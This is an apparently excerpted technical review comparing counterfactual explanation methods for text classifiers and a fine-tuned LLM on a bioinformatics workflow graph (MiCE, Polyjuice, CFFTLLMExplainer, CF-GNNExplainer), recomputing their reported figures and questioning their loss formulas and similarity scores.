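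### Two editors without a graph

The main alternative is to let a second language model rewrite parts of the text. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, train such an editor, based on the T5 language model. For training, a program removes between 20 and 55 per cent of a text's words, starting with the most influential, and puts the text's label in front. It ranks the words using gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in a word's numerical representation would affect the classifier's score. By learning to restore the missing words, the editor also learns which words go with which label.

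To explain why a review came out positive, the program blanks out influential words again but now puts "negative" in front. The editor writes 15 versions, and the classifier labels each one. The program uses binary search to look for the smallest share of blanked words that still flips the label. It carries the three best versions into the next round and runs at most three rounds. Each round after the first takes 180 runs of the editor and 180 of the classifier.

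Training the editor mainly makes the edits smaller. When Ross and colleagues skipped the training, MiCE still flipped the classifier's prediction for 99.5 per cent of film reviews, but it changed 36 per cent of the words instead of 17.3 per cent. MiCE also needs access to the classifier's internals to compute gradients, whereas the WordNet method needs only the output probabilities.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice* by fine-tuning GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences. A user can ask it for a type of change, such as a negation or a deletion. It writes variants without consulting the classifier, and the user selects from them afterwards. Some useful variants do not flip the label. In one example, a classifier labels "It is great for kids" positive and still does so after "scary" replaces "great", which exposes a mistake. A low flip rate therefore counts less against Polyjuice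 than against MiCE. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, also point out that Polyjuice's designers meant it for single sentences, so a whole film review is a poor test of it.

### Results on film reviews and newsgroup posts

Lymperopoulos and colleagues tested 1,000 texts of each kind. They also tried four embedding models in place of WordNet's similarity score, weighting each pair of words by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The table includes AnglE, the embedding model with the highest flip rate on both collections.

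| Method | Reviews flipped | Words changed | Time | Posts flipped | Words changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, contrastive score | 92.7% | 1.0% | 2 h | 92.0% | 3.3% | 2 h 3 min |
| AnglE, contrastive score | 94.4% | 1.1% | 46 min | 90.4% | 2.7% | 1 h 9 min |
| MiCE | 100% | 17.3% | 48 h 38 min | 99.2% | 26.1% | 47 h 24 min |
| Polyjuice | 78.2% | 70.5% | 5 h 2 min | 80.0% | 99.7% | 6 h |

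In a 200-word review, changing 1 per cent of the words means changing two, 17.3 per cent about 35, and 70.5 per cent 141. A reader can take in two swapped words at a glance, but with 35 it is hard to tell which ones changed the classifier's prediction. Polyjuice's 141 changes produce what is practically a different review.

The comparison with MiCE is doubtful for two reasons. MiCE's flip rates and shares of changed words are identical to those Ross and colleagues had published for 5,000 reviews and 7,307 posts, so they may not come from the same texts as the other rows. Ross and colleagues also report about 15 seconds per review, or just over four hours for 1,000 reviews, whereas the comparison gives 48 hours. Different hardware may explain the difference. The WordNet method is faster either way, but it could be about twice as fast rather than 24 times.

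Lymperopoulos and colleagues also show how all three methods edited the same positive review of roughly 90 words. Their program flipped the label by changing one word. MiCE flipped it by changing about a quarter of the text, and left the phrase "conservative, conservative" in the result. Polyjuice changed only the ending, but the new ending made no sense and did not flip the label.

### Can two words change what a review means?

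People need to change more than two words to turn a good review into a bad one. Ross and colleagues looked at 76 film reviews that other researchers had rewritten by hand, changing both the sentiment and the classifier's label. The rewriters changed 14.9 per cent of the words on average, or about 30 in a 200-word review. MiCE changed 17.9 per cent of the words in the same reviews, including only about 30 per cent of the words that the rewriters had changed.

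So if two swaps flip the label of a long, enthusiastic review, the review is probably still enthusiastic and the new label is probably wrong. The edited review is then an adversarial example by Freiesleben's criterion. Lymperopoulos and colleagues did not ask people to label the edited texts, so nobody knows how often this happens. They treat "imperceptible edits" as a virtue, but such edits are more useful for an attack than for an explanation.

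Such an edit can still be informative. In one of MiCE's edits, changing the rating at the end of a glowing review from 7/10 to 4/10 flipped the classifier's prediction to *negative*, although all the praise remained. Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier had learned a shortcut, so they examined 902 edits that changed at most 5 per cent of a review. When the target label was *negative*, the editor removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. When the target was *positive*, it did the same with "4/10". If a review includes a score, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

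Lymperopoulos and colleagues explained the same film-review classifier, but the WordNet version of their method would probably miss the influence of ratings such as "7/10", which is one of the most useful things to know about the model. WordNet has no antonym for "7/10", and the researchers acknowledge that a word missing from WordNet may never be swapped.

### What WordNet contributes

Lymperopoulos and colleagues conclude that embeddings lead to smaller edits than WordNet, changing about 1 per cent of words rather than 10 per cent. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of embeddings, because every embedding run used the contrastive score, while most of the WordNet runs used the fluency score. When both used the contrastive score, WordNet changed 1 per cent of the words in film reviews and the four embedding models changed between 1.1 and 1.7 per cent.

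Embeddings do not consistently flip more labels than WordNet. On film reviews, AnglE flipped the labels of 17 more texts per thousand than WordNet, a second embedding model matched WordNet, and the other two flipped about 40 fewer per thousand. On newsgroup posts, WordNet flipped more than any of the four, although the embedding models changed fewer words. The clearest advantage of embeddings is speed, because looking up every word in WordNet is slow.

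The WordNet score hardly helps with adjectives. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *WordNet-based similarity metrics for adjectives*, notes that WordNet has no established similarity measure for them. Unlike nouns, adjectives have no "is a" parents. The code that computes the score (Bethard, Bird and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.corpus.reader.wordnet*) joins them at an artificial top node, so any two adjectives with different meanings are two steps apart and score 1/3, whether the pair is "good" and "bad" or "good" and "wooden". Adverbs have the same problem.

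If Lymperopoulos and colleagues used the score in this form, then nearly every assignment in the run restricted to adjectives and adverbs had the same total weight, so the pairs depended on the list of candidates and on how the program broke ties. Yet the flip rate was almost the same as in the unrestricted run, which suggests that the flips were mostly due to the beam search.

Gilo and Markovitch tested whether WordNet antonyms help a search program that combines several kinds of edit. Removing the antonyms made no significant difference to the size of the edits on any of eight datasets, but removing lists of words that are unusually common in the target class made the edits significantly larger on all eight. On one set of film reviews, the average edit was 8.8 per cent of the text with everything included, 8.6 per cent without antonyms and 13.5 per cent without the word lists. The classifier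 was a random forest, a much simpler model than RoBERTa, and the program also used a language model to suggest words, which may have supplied the same antonyms.

Lymperopoulos and colleagues defend WordNet mainly because it is transparent. Anyone can trace the path between two words in it, whereas an embedding model gives only a number. The path from "joy" to "defeat" does show why the program tried that swap, but not why the classifier reacted to it. The version that flipped 92.7 per cent also relied on the graph neural network, which doesn't show why it selected a pair. The only fully traceable version they report used the exact algorithm and the fluency score. It flipped 89.2 per cent, changed 8 per cent of the words and took over four hours.

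### Using a graph to fix what must stay

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses ConceptNet, a graph that links everyday concepts, to determine which words a new text must keep rather than which to replace. The method is meant to create extra training examples for sentiment classifiers, not to explain an existing model, so it does not use such a model to generate the texts.

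Small edits were unsatisfactory because they could leave a review's sentiment unchanged. One negative review says it is "amazing" that the filmmakers had the guts to call their film *Wuthering Heights*. An earlier method replaced "amazing" with its near-opposite "unimpressive", but the review stayed negative. The original word was positive, but the sentence was sarcastic, and a dictionary of opposites does not account for sarcasm.

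Howard and colleagues instead use a program that links words and phrases in the review to ConceptNet. Most of the linked items are nouns, such as "film", "talents" and "source material", so the words that carry the sentiment are usually free to change. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on positive text then writes a new sentence from the opening of the old one. It looks for

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} (1 - C_j)$$

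Here $x$ is the opening and $p$ is the probability that the positive model assigns to the new text $y$. $C_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th required word or phrase appears in $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the large weight $\lambda$ heavily penalizes leaving one out. To turn a positive review negative, the method uses a model fine-tuned on negative text.

This produces more natural sentences than swapping antonyms. For example, a positive review of a video game ends with the writer saying they can't wait to buy it for another console, and in the new version the writer "can't recommend it". But such texts would be hard to use as explanations, because much of the sentence may change at once. Someone would have to undo the changes one at a time and rerun the classifier to learn which ones mattered.

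ConceptNet also keeps the words without preserving their meaning. In one rewritten version of the *Wuthering Heights* review, the required word "guts" appears as a verb in the phrase "guts its source material", although the sentence is supposed to praise the film.

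## How CFFTLLMExplainer deletes parts of a workflow graph

CFFTLLMExplainer deletes parts of a graph, which a program writes out as text for the language model, whereas methods based on WordNet or ConceptNet change the words of an ordinary text. Wang and colleagues described it in a paper for a workshop at KDD, a data-mining conference, and posted the paper online in September 2025. A program chooses the deletions by comparing texts, without using the language model being explained. The model receives the reduced graph only after the search ends.

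### The graph and the task

BioToolKG describes software for analysing genetic data. It has eight types of node, including tools and the databases that supply their data. Its fourteen types of relation show, for example, what a tool takes as input, what it produces and where to download a file.

In the task Wang and colleagues call pathfinding, the model receives a graph and must output a chain of tools that leads from a database to a result. Their test case is transcript assembly, which pieces together whole RNA molecules from the short fragments that a sequencing machine reads. The workflow starts from NCBI, a large public collection of genetic data, and uses four tools. HISAT2 finds where each fragment belongs on the genome, SAMtools sorts the matches, Scallop joins them into transcripts, and Gffcompare checks the transcripts against known ones.

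The researchers designed this workflow themselves, following standard practice, rather than generating it with a language model. Generated workflows may contain meaningless connections, which would make deletions hard to interpret. However, the base model was probably trained on text about the standard workflow, so it may still name a tool that has been deleted from the graph.

A program turns the full graph and the reduced graph into prompts using the same template, so the prompts differ only in the deleted parts.

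### The adapter

The base model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it with three passes over instructions and answers built from BioToolKG. To save memory, they used QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the base model's weights at 4 bits each.

They trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 on four matrices in every layer. All four belong to the attention mechanism, which lets the model use information from other tokens when it processes each one. The sizes of the matrices in this Llama model account for the number of trained values:

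| Matrix | Size | Values in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 by 4,096 | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 |
| Key | 1,024 by 4,096 | 8 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 40,960 |
| Value | 1,024 by 4,096 | 8 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 40,960 |
| Output | 4,096 by 4,096 | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 |
| All four | | 212,992 |

The key and value matrices are smaller because four sets of queries share each set of keys and values. The model has 32 layers, so the adapters have 32 × 212,992 = 6,815,744 parameters. This matches the 6.8 million Wang and colleagues report, or 0.0848 per cent of all the parameters. They set the constant $\alpha$ in the LoRA formula to 32, so the model multiplies each update by 32/8 = 4 before adding it.

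The training loss fell below 0.05 within a few hundred steps. At that level, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 95 per cent on average, so it had learned to reproduce its training texts almost word for word. The low loss doesn't show whether the model uses the graph in a prompt or repeats what it learned in training.

### A mask on every node and edge

A graph with 20 nodes and edges in total has 1,048,576 possible sets of deletions. To avoid trying each one, CFFTLLMExplainer gives every node and edge a mask between 0 and 1. A mask near 1 keeps the item, and a mask near 0 deletes it. Because masks can take any value in that range, the method can compute how a slight change in each mask would affect the loss, then adjust all the masks at once.

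In the end, though, an edge is either in the graph or not. The Gumbel-sigmoid formula produces masks that are nearly always close to 0 or 1 but still change smoothly. *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, which used such masks to switch off weights in neural networks, derives it in this form:

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The program learns a number $\ell$, called a logit, for each node and edge. A high logit makes the node or edge likely to stay. The values $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random noise from the Gumbel distribution, each computed as $-\ln(-\ln U)$, where $U$ is a new random number between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates keeping from deleting.

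The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains the trick as a noisy comparison between two scores, $\ell$ for "keep" and 0 for "delete". The program adds separate noise to each score and checks which is larger. Without noise, the result would jump from 0 to 1 as $\ell$ crosses 0, but the average of many noisy comparisons rises smoothly with $\ell$.

Suppose an edge has a logit of 1 and the program draws noise values of 0.2 and 0.9. The sum is 1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the mask would be σ(0.3), or 0.57, which neither keeps nor deletes the edge. Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 0.15, which gives σ(0.3/0.15) = σ(2), or 0.88. When an item's logit is 0, about 80 per cent of masks fall between 0.1 and 0.9 at a temperature of 1, compared with 16 per cent at 0.15.

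The temperature does not affect the chance that a mask ends up above one half. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) proves that this chance is always $\sigma(\ell)$, because dividing by a positive temperature cannot change the sign of the sum. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), one of the original papers on the technique, gives the same result as $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, where $\alpha = e^{\ell}$.

Wang and colleagues print the formula with a single noise term. So does *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), which uses masks to pick out the sentences that support a model's answer. With one term, the chance of a mask above one half becomes $1 - e^{-\alpha}$:

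| Logit | Chance of keeping, two noise terms | Chance of keeping, one noise term |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 73% | 93% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.9% |

An item that should have a 50 per cent chance of staying then stays 63 per cent of the time. The search can compensate by learning lower logits, so the error, if the code contains it, won't necessarily harm the final graph. But anyone who converts the logits to percentages with the usual formula will underestimate how often the program kept each item.

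### Measuring the change in meaning

The search needs a number for how much the meaning of the graph has changed. Wang and colleagues get it from TF-IDF, a decades-old method from search engines. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of weights, one for each word. A word gets a high weight if it occurs often in that text and rarely in others. The semantic divergence is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

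$$D = 1 - \frac{t(G) \cdot t(G_c)}{\lVert t(G) \rVert \, \lVert t(G_c) \rVert}$$

Here $G$ is the original graph, $G_c$ is the reduced one, and $t$ is the list of weights for the graph's text.

If a text consisted only of the names of the four tools, each with a weight of 1, its full list would be (1, 1, 1, 1). Deleting Scallop would change the list to (1, 1, 0, 1). The two lists have a dot product of 3 and lengths of 2 and √3, so their cosine similarity is 3/(2√3), or 0.866, and the divergence is 0.134. Deleting HISAT2 instead would give the same similarity and divergence.

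| Tools deleted | Cosine similarity | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| any one | 0.866 | 0.134 |
| any two | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| any three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The divergence therefore depends on how many tools are missing, not on which ones. To a biologist, though, deleting one tool can matter more than deleting another, because Scallop does the assembly while Gffcompare only checks the result. The language model may also be able to guess some missing tools from the remaining ones, but not others.

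The score favours some deletions when the weights differ. Suppose Scallop has a weight of 2, because its name is rarer or appears twice, and the other three tools each have a weight of 1. Deleting Scallop then produces a divergence of 0.345, while deleting any other tool produces 0.074. But the weights reflect how often words occur, and a rare name may matter little to the answer. Ordinary TF-IDF also ignores word order, so a text that lists the same four tools backwards has a divergence of 0, although the workflow it describes could not run.

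A text either contains the word "Scallop" or does not, so the program must convert a mask of 0.3 to a yes or a no before counting words. Small changes to the mask then leave the text unchanged, and the search cannot tell which way to adjust the mask. One solution is to skip the text during the search and multiply each tool's weight by its mask, so that Scallop counts as 0.3 of a mention.

### Six terms in one loss

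Wang and colleagues combine the divergence with five other terms in a single loss:

$$L = L_{\text{sparse}} + 400\,D + 0.05\,L_{\text{entropy}} + 10\,L_{\text{preserve}} + 10\,L_{\text{retain}} + 5\,L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The table shows a simple form of each term, and the code may use a more refined one. In the table, $m_i$ is the mask of a node and $m_e$ is the mask of an edge.

| Term | Simple form | Purpose |
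|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | $0.1 \sum_i m_i + 0.5 \sum_e c_e m_e$ | a small structure |
| Semantic divergence | $1 - \cos(t(G), t(G_c))$ | a change in meaning |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i \left[ m_i \ln m_i + (1 - m_i) \ln (1 - m_i) \right]$ | masks close to 0 or 1 |
| Structure preservation | $\max\left(0,\; K - \sum_i H(m_i - 0.5)\right)$ | at least $K$ nodes left |
| Hard retention | $\sum_{i \in R} (1 - m_i)$ | required nodes $R$ stay |
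| Laplacian smoothness | $\sum_{(i,j)} (m_i - m_j)^2$ | linked nodes stay or go together |

In the sparsity term, the weight $c_e$ depends on the type of relation. Wang and colleagues set it to 4 for inputs and outputs, 1 for the link that marks the end of the workflow and 0.5 for downloads. A fully kept input edge adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the loss, while a download edge adds 0.25 and a node adds 0.1. These weights bring knowledge of the field into the search, since the flow of data between tools counts for more than a file's source.

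The entropy term is largest for a mask of 0.5, where it equals 0.69, and zero for a mask of 0 or 1. At a weight of 0.05, it can change the loss by at most 0.035 per mask, so most of the push towards 0 or 1 must come from the low temperature.

The smoothness term can favor deleting tools at the ends of a chain. If the four tools form a chain, deleting Gffcompare at the end leaves one link between a kept and a deleted node and adds 5 to the loss, while deleting Scallop in the middle leaves two such links and adds 10. Since the toy divergence is the same for both, the search would delete from the ends. Anyone claiming that the deleted tools matter most to the language model therefore has to rule out that they were selected for their position in the chain. The term also doesn't limit the total amount deleted, because it is zero both when every node is kept and when every node is deleted.

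When tools tie, random noise can also determine which one is deleted. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* checked for this by training two masks separately for each of 100 cases, and the two overlapped by 93 per cent on average. Wang and colleagues report one learned set of masks for their workflow case study, so readers can't tell whether a second search would delete the same tools.

### The signs in the formula

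Wang and colleagues want a small deletion that changes the meaning as much as possible. Minimising the loss as printed would instead favour the smallest graph that still reads like the full one. The masks represent how much to keep, so minimising the sparsity term leaves few nodes and edges, while minimising $400\,D$ keeps the text similar to the original.

With these weights, deleting Gffcompare and its link in the toy example lowers the sparsity term by 2.1 but adds 400 × 0.134, or 53.6, for the divergence, so the program would keep the tool.

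In the reported curves, however, the divergence rises during the search as the graph becomes sparser. The explanation that best fits is that the code subtracts the divergence, so the search favors increasing it. The divergence could also rise under the printed signs if the prompt's fixed wording were so long that each tool carried only about a hundredth of the text's weight. A deletion would then reduce the sparsity penalty more than it increased the divergence penalty. That would be an odd way to pursue the stated aim, because the most heavily weighted term would work against it.

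Reading the masks instead as how far to delete each item does not help, because the printed loss would then be smallest when the program deleted nothing. This reading would also contradict the paper's heatmaps, in which darker colours mark the nodes and edges more likely to remain.

If the code does subtract the divergence, only the preservation and retention terms limit how much is deleted, because the sparsity term also rewards removal. In the toy example these two terms are weak. Deleting the first tool improves the objective by 53.6, the second by a further 63.6 and the third by a further 82.8. Since the gain grows with each deletion, a penalty of 10 per missing node would not stop the search from removing more. The actual terms may be scaled differently, but the search did remove at least three tools (Scallop, SAMtools and Gffcompare) from a workflow of four, which is hard to call a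 minimal change.

The preservation term also relies on a step function, written $H$ in the table, which is 1 when a mask is above the threshold and 0 when it is below. This is a problem because moving a mask from 0.80 to 0.79 leaves the step at 1, so the gradient is zero. The penalty is added to the total, but its gradient doesn't indicate which mask to raise. *GumBolt* (2018) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace the step with a steep sigmoid. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* instead uses a straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard 0 or 1 when computing the result but uses the gradient of the soft mask. If Wang and colleagues' code does neither, hard retention is the only term that actively keeps nodes in the graph.

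These points apply to the formulas as published. A minus sign or a smoothed step in the code would resolve several of them, and the curves suggest that the code differs from the formula in at least one sign.

### A search that never runs the language model

A counterfactual has to change the model's output, but the loss of CFFTLLMExplainer doesn't include the language model. The search instead uses a surrogate signal, a score that takes little compute and replaces the model's output. This score compares the original prompt with the reduced prompt, so it measures how much the input has changed. Someone has to run the model to find out whether the output changes too.

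Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the search separate from the language model, which they argue makes the explanations more general and easier to interpret. Their argument has some merit. The base model and the fine-tuned model can be given the same reduced graph, so any difference between their answers cannot come from a difference between their prompts. A search tuned to the fine-tuned model might find a deletion that confuses only that model, which would make the comparison unfair.

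TF-IDF is also faster than asking a language model, since computing it takes a tiny fraction of a second. If a model needs ten seconds to write an answer at each step, a search with 500 steps would take 83 minutes for one workflow. The model's answer is also text, and the choice of each word interrupts the gradient in the same way as a step function.

But this generality limits what the deletions can show. With the same settings, the search would make the same deletions (apart from the noise) for the base model, the fine-tuned model, or a model that ignores its prompt and always gives the same answer. So the selection of Scallop is not evidence that the fine-tuned model depends on Scallop. That evidence can only come from running the model afterwards and comparing the effect of deleting Scallop with the effects of other deletions.

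### CF-GNNExplainer, which consults the model at every step

The earlier *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of mask but guides it with the model being explained. It explains graph neural networks that assign a class to each node. It does not involve language models or fine-tuning, and its test graphs lack the labelled relations of a knowledge graph.

The method starts with every link in place and gives each one a mask. At every step, a program deletes the links with masks below the threshold and runs the model on the remaining graph. If the predicted class changes, the program has found a counterfactual, and it remembers the one with the fewest deletions. It then adjusts the masks to reduce this loss:

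$$L = -\,\mathbb{1}\left[f(v) = f(\bar{v})\right] \cdot \text{NLL}\left(f(v),\, g(\bar{v})\right) + \beta\, d(v, \bar{v})$$

Here $v$ is the node with its original links and $\bar{v}$ is the same node after the deletions. The function $g$ is the explained model with masks added and its weights unchanged. NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability $g$ assigns to the original class, so it is 0.11 at a probability of 90 per cent and 0.51 at 60 per cent. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the original class becomes less likely. The distance $d$ counts the deleted links.

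The bracket equals 1 while the prediction is unchanged and 0 once it flips. After a flip, only the distance term is left, so the program starts restoring links. This moves the search toward the boundary where the model changes its answer, which is where the nearest counterfactual lies. CFFTLLMExplainer has no such boundary, since its divergence keeps growing with every tool it removes. Its sparsity term also counts what remains in the graph, whereas the distance term of Lucic and colleagues counts what has been removed.

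Lucic and colleagues also deal with the step function, by cutting off their masks at 0.5 but computing the gradient on the values before the cut. Their printed algorithm has an error of its own, because it adds the gradient where minimising the loss requires subtracting it. The method works well in their tests, so the code presumably has the right sign. This is a good reason not to conclude from a printed formula alone that Wang and colleagues' program optimises in the wrong direction.

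The tests used artificial networks in which small patterns, such as a ring of six nodes, are attached to a larger structure. The model has to recognise whether a node belongs to a pattern. Lucic and colleagues compared their method with two simple alternatives. One deletes every link that touches the node, without running the model. The other tries random deletions and keeps the smallest set that changes the model's prediction.

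| Method | Tree with rings | Tree with grids | Dense network with house shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 79% flipped, 2.1 links | 93% flipped, 1.5 links | 61% flipped, 2.4 links |
| Delete all the node's links | 54% flipped, 2.1 links | 39% flipped, 2.3 links | 79% flipped, 10.6 links |
| Random deletions, checked | 100% flipped, 4.7 links | 100% flipped, 9.1 links | 100% flipped, 503 links |

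The fixed rule is the closest of the three to a surrogate signal because it chooses deletions using only the graph. On the tree with rings, it removed as many links as CF-GNNExplainer but flipped far fewer predictions. On both trees, it failed for every node that belonged to a pattern. It did better on the dense network but needed four times as many deletions. Random deletion always flipped the prediction eventually, because the program checked each attempt against the model, but it removed about 500 links on the dense network. Checking against the model is therefore enough to get valid counterfactuals, and following the model's gradient keeps them small.

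The researchers built the patterns, so they knew which links should matter. For nodes in a pattern, 94 to 96 per cent of CF-GNNExplainer's explanations removed only links inside that pattern, compared with 17 to 77 per cent for random deletions.

Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, ran the method on four networks. It flipped every prediction on the dense network and two real citation networks, with an average of one to three deletions. Lucic and colleagues had found a rate of 61 per cent on the dense network. On the tree with rings, the method flipped only 39 per cent, about half of what they had found. The explained models may account for both differences, since each group trained its own.

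Villia and colleagues also tested whether all the deletions were necessary by applying every smaller combination of them and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. On the citation network Cora, it stayed the same for only 7 per cent of combinations, so much of what the method deleted was superfluous. However, this figure is an average over all the counterfactuals found during a search, and the early ones tend to be larger than the one the program finally returns. They also note that the method can only delete links.

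This approach needs adapting for a language model. A graph neural network receives its links as numbers, so the search can give a link a partial strength, such as 0.3. A word in a prompt, such as "Scallop", is either present or absent, although a program with access to the model's weights could shrink the numbers that represent it. A language model also answers in free text, so the researcher has to define what counts as a change in the answer, such as a different set of tools.

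Explaining a workflow as small as the one Wang and colleagues studied may not require a gradient. In a graph with 12 nodes, there are 12 ways to delete one node and 66 ways to delete two. At ten seconds each, running the fine-tuned model on all 78 reduced graphs would take 13 minutes, and running the base model on them would take another 13. If no single deletion changed the answer but deleting one of the pairs did, that pair would be a smallest counterfactual by number of nodes deleted, at least if the model's answers stay the same when it is rerun.

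## What the workflow-graph experiment shows about fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues studied only one workflow, transcript assembly. The search deleted Scallop, SAMtools and Gffcompare from the workflow's graph. They gave the full and reduced graphs to both the base model and the fine-tuned one, then extracted the tools named in each answer.

| Model | Answer to the full graph | Answer to the reduced graph |
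|---|---|---|
| Base | HISAT2, SAMtools, Scallop, Gffcompare | NCBI, HISAT2, Gffcompare |
| Fine-tuned | HISAT2, SAMtools, Scallop, Gffcompare | Ballgown, Cufflinks, Ensembl, HISAT2, IGV, StringTie, VEP |

Some of the fine-tuned model's new tools are sensible substitutes, such as StringTie and Cufflinks, which assemble transcripts as Scallop does. Others do different jobs, such as IGV, which displays genome data, and VEP, which predicts the effects of mutations. The base model named Gffcompare although the reduced graph no longer contained it, so it either reproduced the standard workflow from its training or inferred the tool from the rest of the graph.

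### Recomputing the overlaps

Wang and colleagues compare answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items in both lists together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The paper's appendix lists the tools from every answer, so anyone can recalculate the similarities. The fine-tuned model's answers to the two graphs have 4 and 7 entries and share only HISAT2, so their similarity is 1/(4 + 7 − 1), or 1/10. The base model's answers have 4 and 3 entries and share HISAT2 and Gffcompare, so their similarity is 2/(4 + 3 − 2), or 2/5.

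When the researchers removed the nodes to which the model paid most attention, the fine-tuned model named NCBI, HISAT2, STAR and StringTie. Only HISAT2 is from the original four, so the similarity is 1/(4 + 4 − 1), or 1/7. After one random deletion of edges, the model named eight items, two of them (HISAT2 and SAMtools) from the original four, for a similarity of 2/(4 + 8 − 2), or 2/10. These calculations count NCBI as an item, although it is a database, because this is the only way to reproduce the paper's figure of 0.14 for the high-attention deletion.

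The paper's main text doesn't quite match these lists. It calls the seven items "an entirely different set", but HISAT2 is in both lists. It also gives the similarity as 0.1018 in one place, but to produce that fraction, two lists would need more than a hundred different items between them. Perhaps the figure comes from the words of the full answers, or from an average over several runs. Another score, 0.544, is labelled a cosine similarity in a table and a cosine dissimilarity in the text. If it is a similarity, the dissimilarity is 0.456.

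The other two scores are consistent with the lists. An edit distance of 6 means keeping HISAT2, replacing three tools and inserting three. A path overlap of 0.25 means the two chains share only their first tool, out of a possible four.

### What the base model adds to the comparison

The paper's main analysis uses three of the four answers and leaves out the base model's answer to the reduced graph. That answer is essential for judging the effect of fine-tuning. The deletion reduced the fine-tuned model's similarity to its original answer from 1 to 0.1, a fall of 0.9. But it also reduced the base model's from 1 to 0.4, a fall of 0.6. Two thirds of the change would therefore have happened without any fine-tuning, and the part that fine-tuning can account for is

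$$(1 - J_{\text{fine-tuned}}) - (1 - J_{\text{base}}) = 0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$$

Wang and colleagues gave both models ten more reduced graphs, eight with random deletions and two with deletions chosen by attention. Each had the same number of deletions as the learned graph. In the "same types" versions, the node types also matched, so that one tool replaced another. The table gives the similarity of each answer to the original four tools. "New items" are items other than the original four and NCBI.

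| Parts deleted | Base | Fine-tuned | Difference | New items, base | New items, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by CFFTLLMExplainer | 2/5 | 1/10 | 0.30 | 0 | 6 |
| Random nodes, first try | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Random nodes, second try | 3/6 | 3/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random nodes, same types | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random edges, first try | 2/5 | 2/10 | 0.20 | 0 | 5 |
| Random edges, second try | 3/4 | 3/6 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
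| Random nodes and edges, first try | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random nodes and edges, second try | 2/4 | 2/9 | 0.28 | 0 | 5 |
| Random nodes and edges, same types | 2/4 | 3/8 | 0.13 | 0 | 4 |
| Low-attention nodes | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-attention nodes | 2/5 | 1/7 | 0.26 | 0 | 2 |

The learned deletion has the largest difference, but only by a small margin. A random deletion reached 0.28, and removing high-attention nodes reached 0.26. Wang and colleagues write that most random deletions changed the answer only marginally, but the fine-tuned model's average similarity after a random deletion was 0.47, and on three of the eight graphs it was below 0.4.

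The clearest effect of fine-tuning is in the last two columns. Across all eleven reduced graphs, the base model named the original tools 27 times and the fine-tuned model 26 times, so fine-tuning hardly changed how many of them survived. But the base model added one new item in total, and the fine-tuned model added 27. On eight graphs only the fine-tuned model added something, and on none did only the base model do so. If fine-tuning made no difference, a split that lopsided would come up about once in 128 tries. (That figure treats the graphs as independent, which is generous, since all of them are versions of one workflow.)

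The experiment does seem to show an effect of fine-tuning, though not quite the one the paper describes. The fine-tuned model tends to fill out incomplete graphs with other tools, and it does this after many kinds of deletion. It may have learned to produce full pipelines from the workflows in its training examples, or it may just give longer answers whenever a prompt is unfamiliar.

### One answer per graph

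Wang and colleagues list one answer for each combination of model and graph, although answers can vary between runs. Four of the fine-tuned model's eleven answers to reduced graphs contain at least four new items. If the model produces such answers at random at that rate, regardless of what is missing from the graph, the graph chosen by CFFTLLMExplainer had a 36 per cent chance of getting one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the base model, treats this variation as a serious problem. It averages results over 4 to 64 answers to each test question, drawn at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some randomness in word choice. Always choosing the most likely word led to more repetition and to results that varied a lot between versions of the model saved at different points in training.

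Repeated sampling would not be enough either, because a model may also react simply because the prompt has changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1 per cent, so the first result is little evidence that the answers depend on gender. In a separate test on two Llama models, the effect of an edit was larger than the variation between repeated runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, it was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

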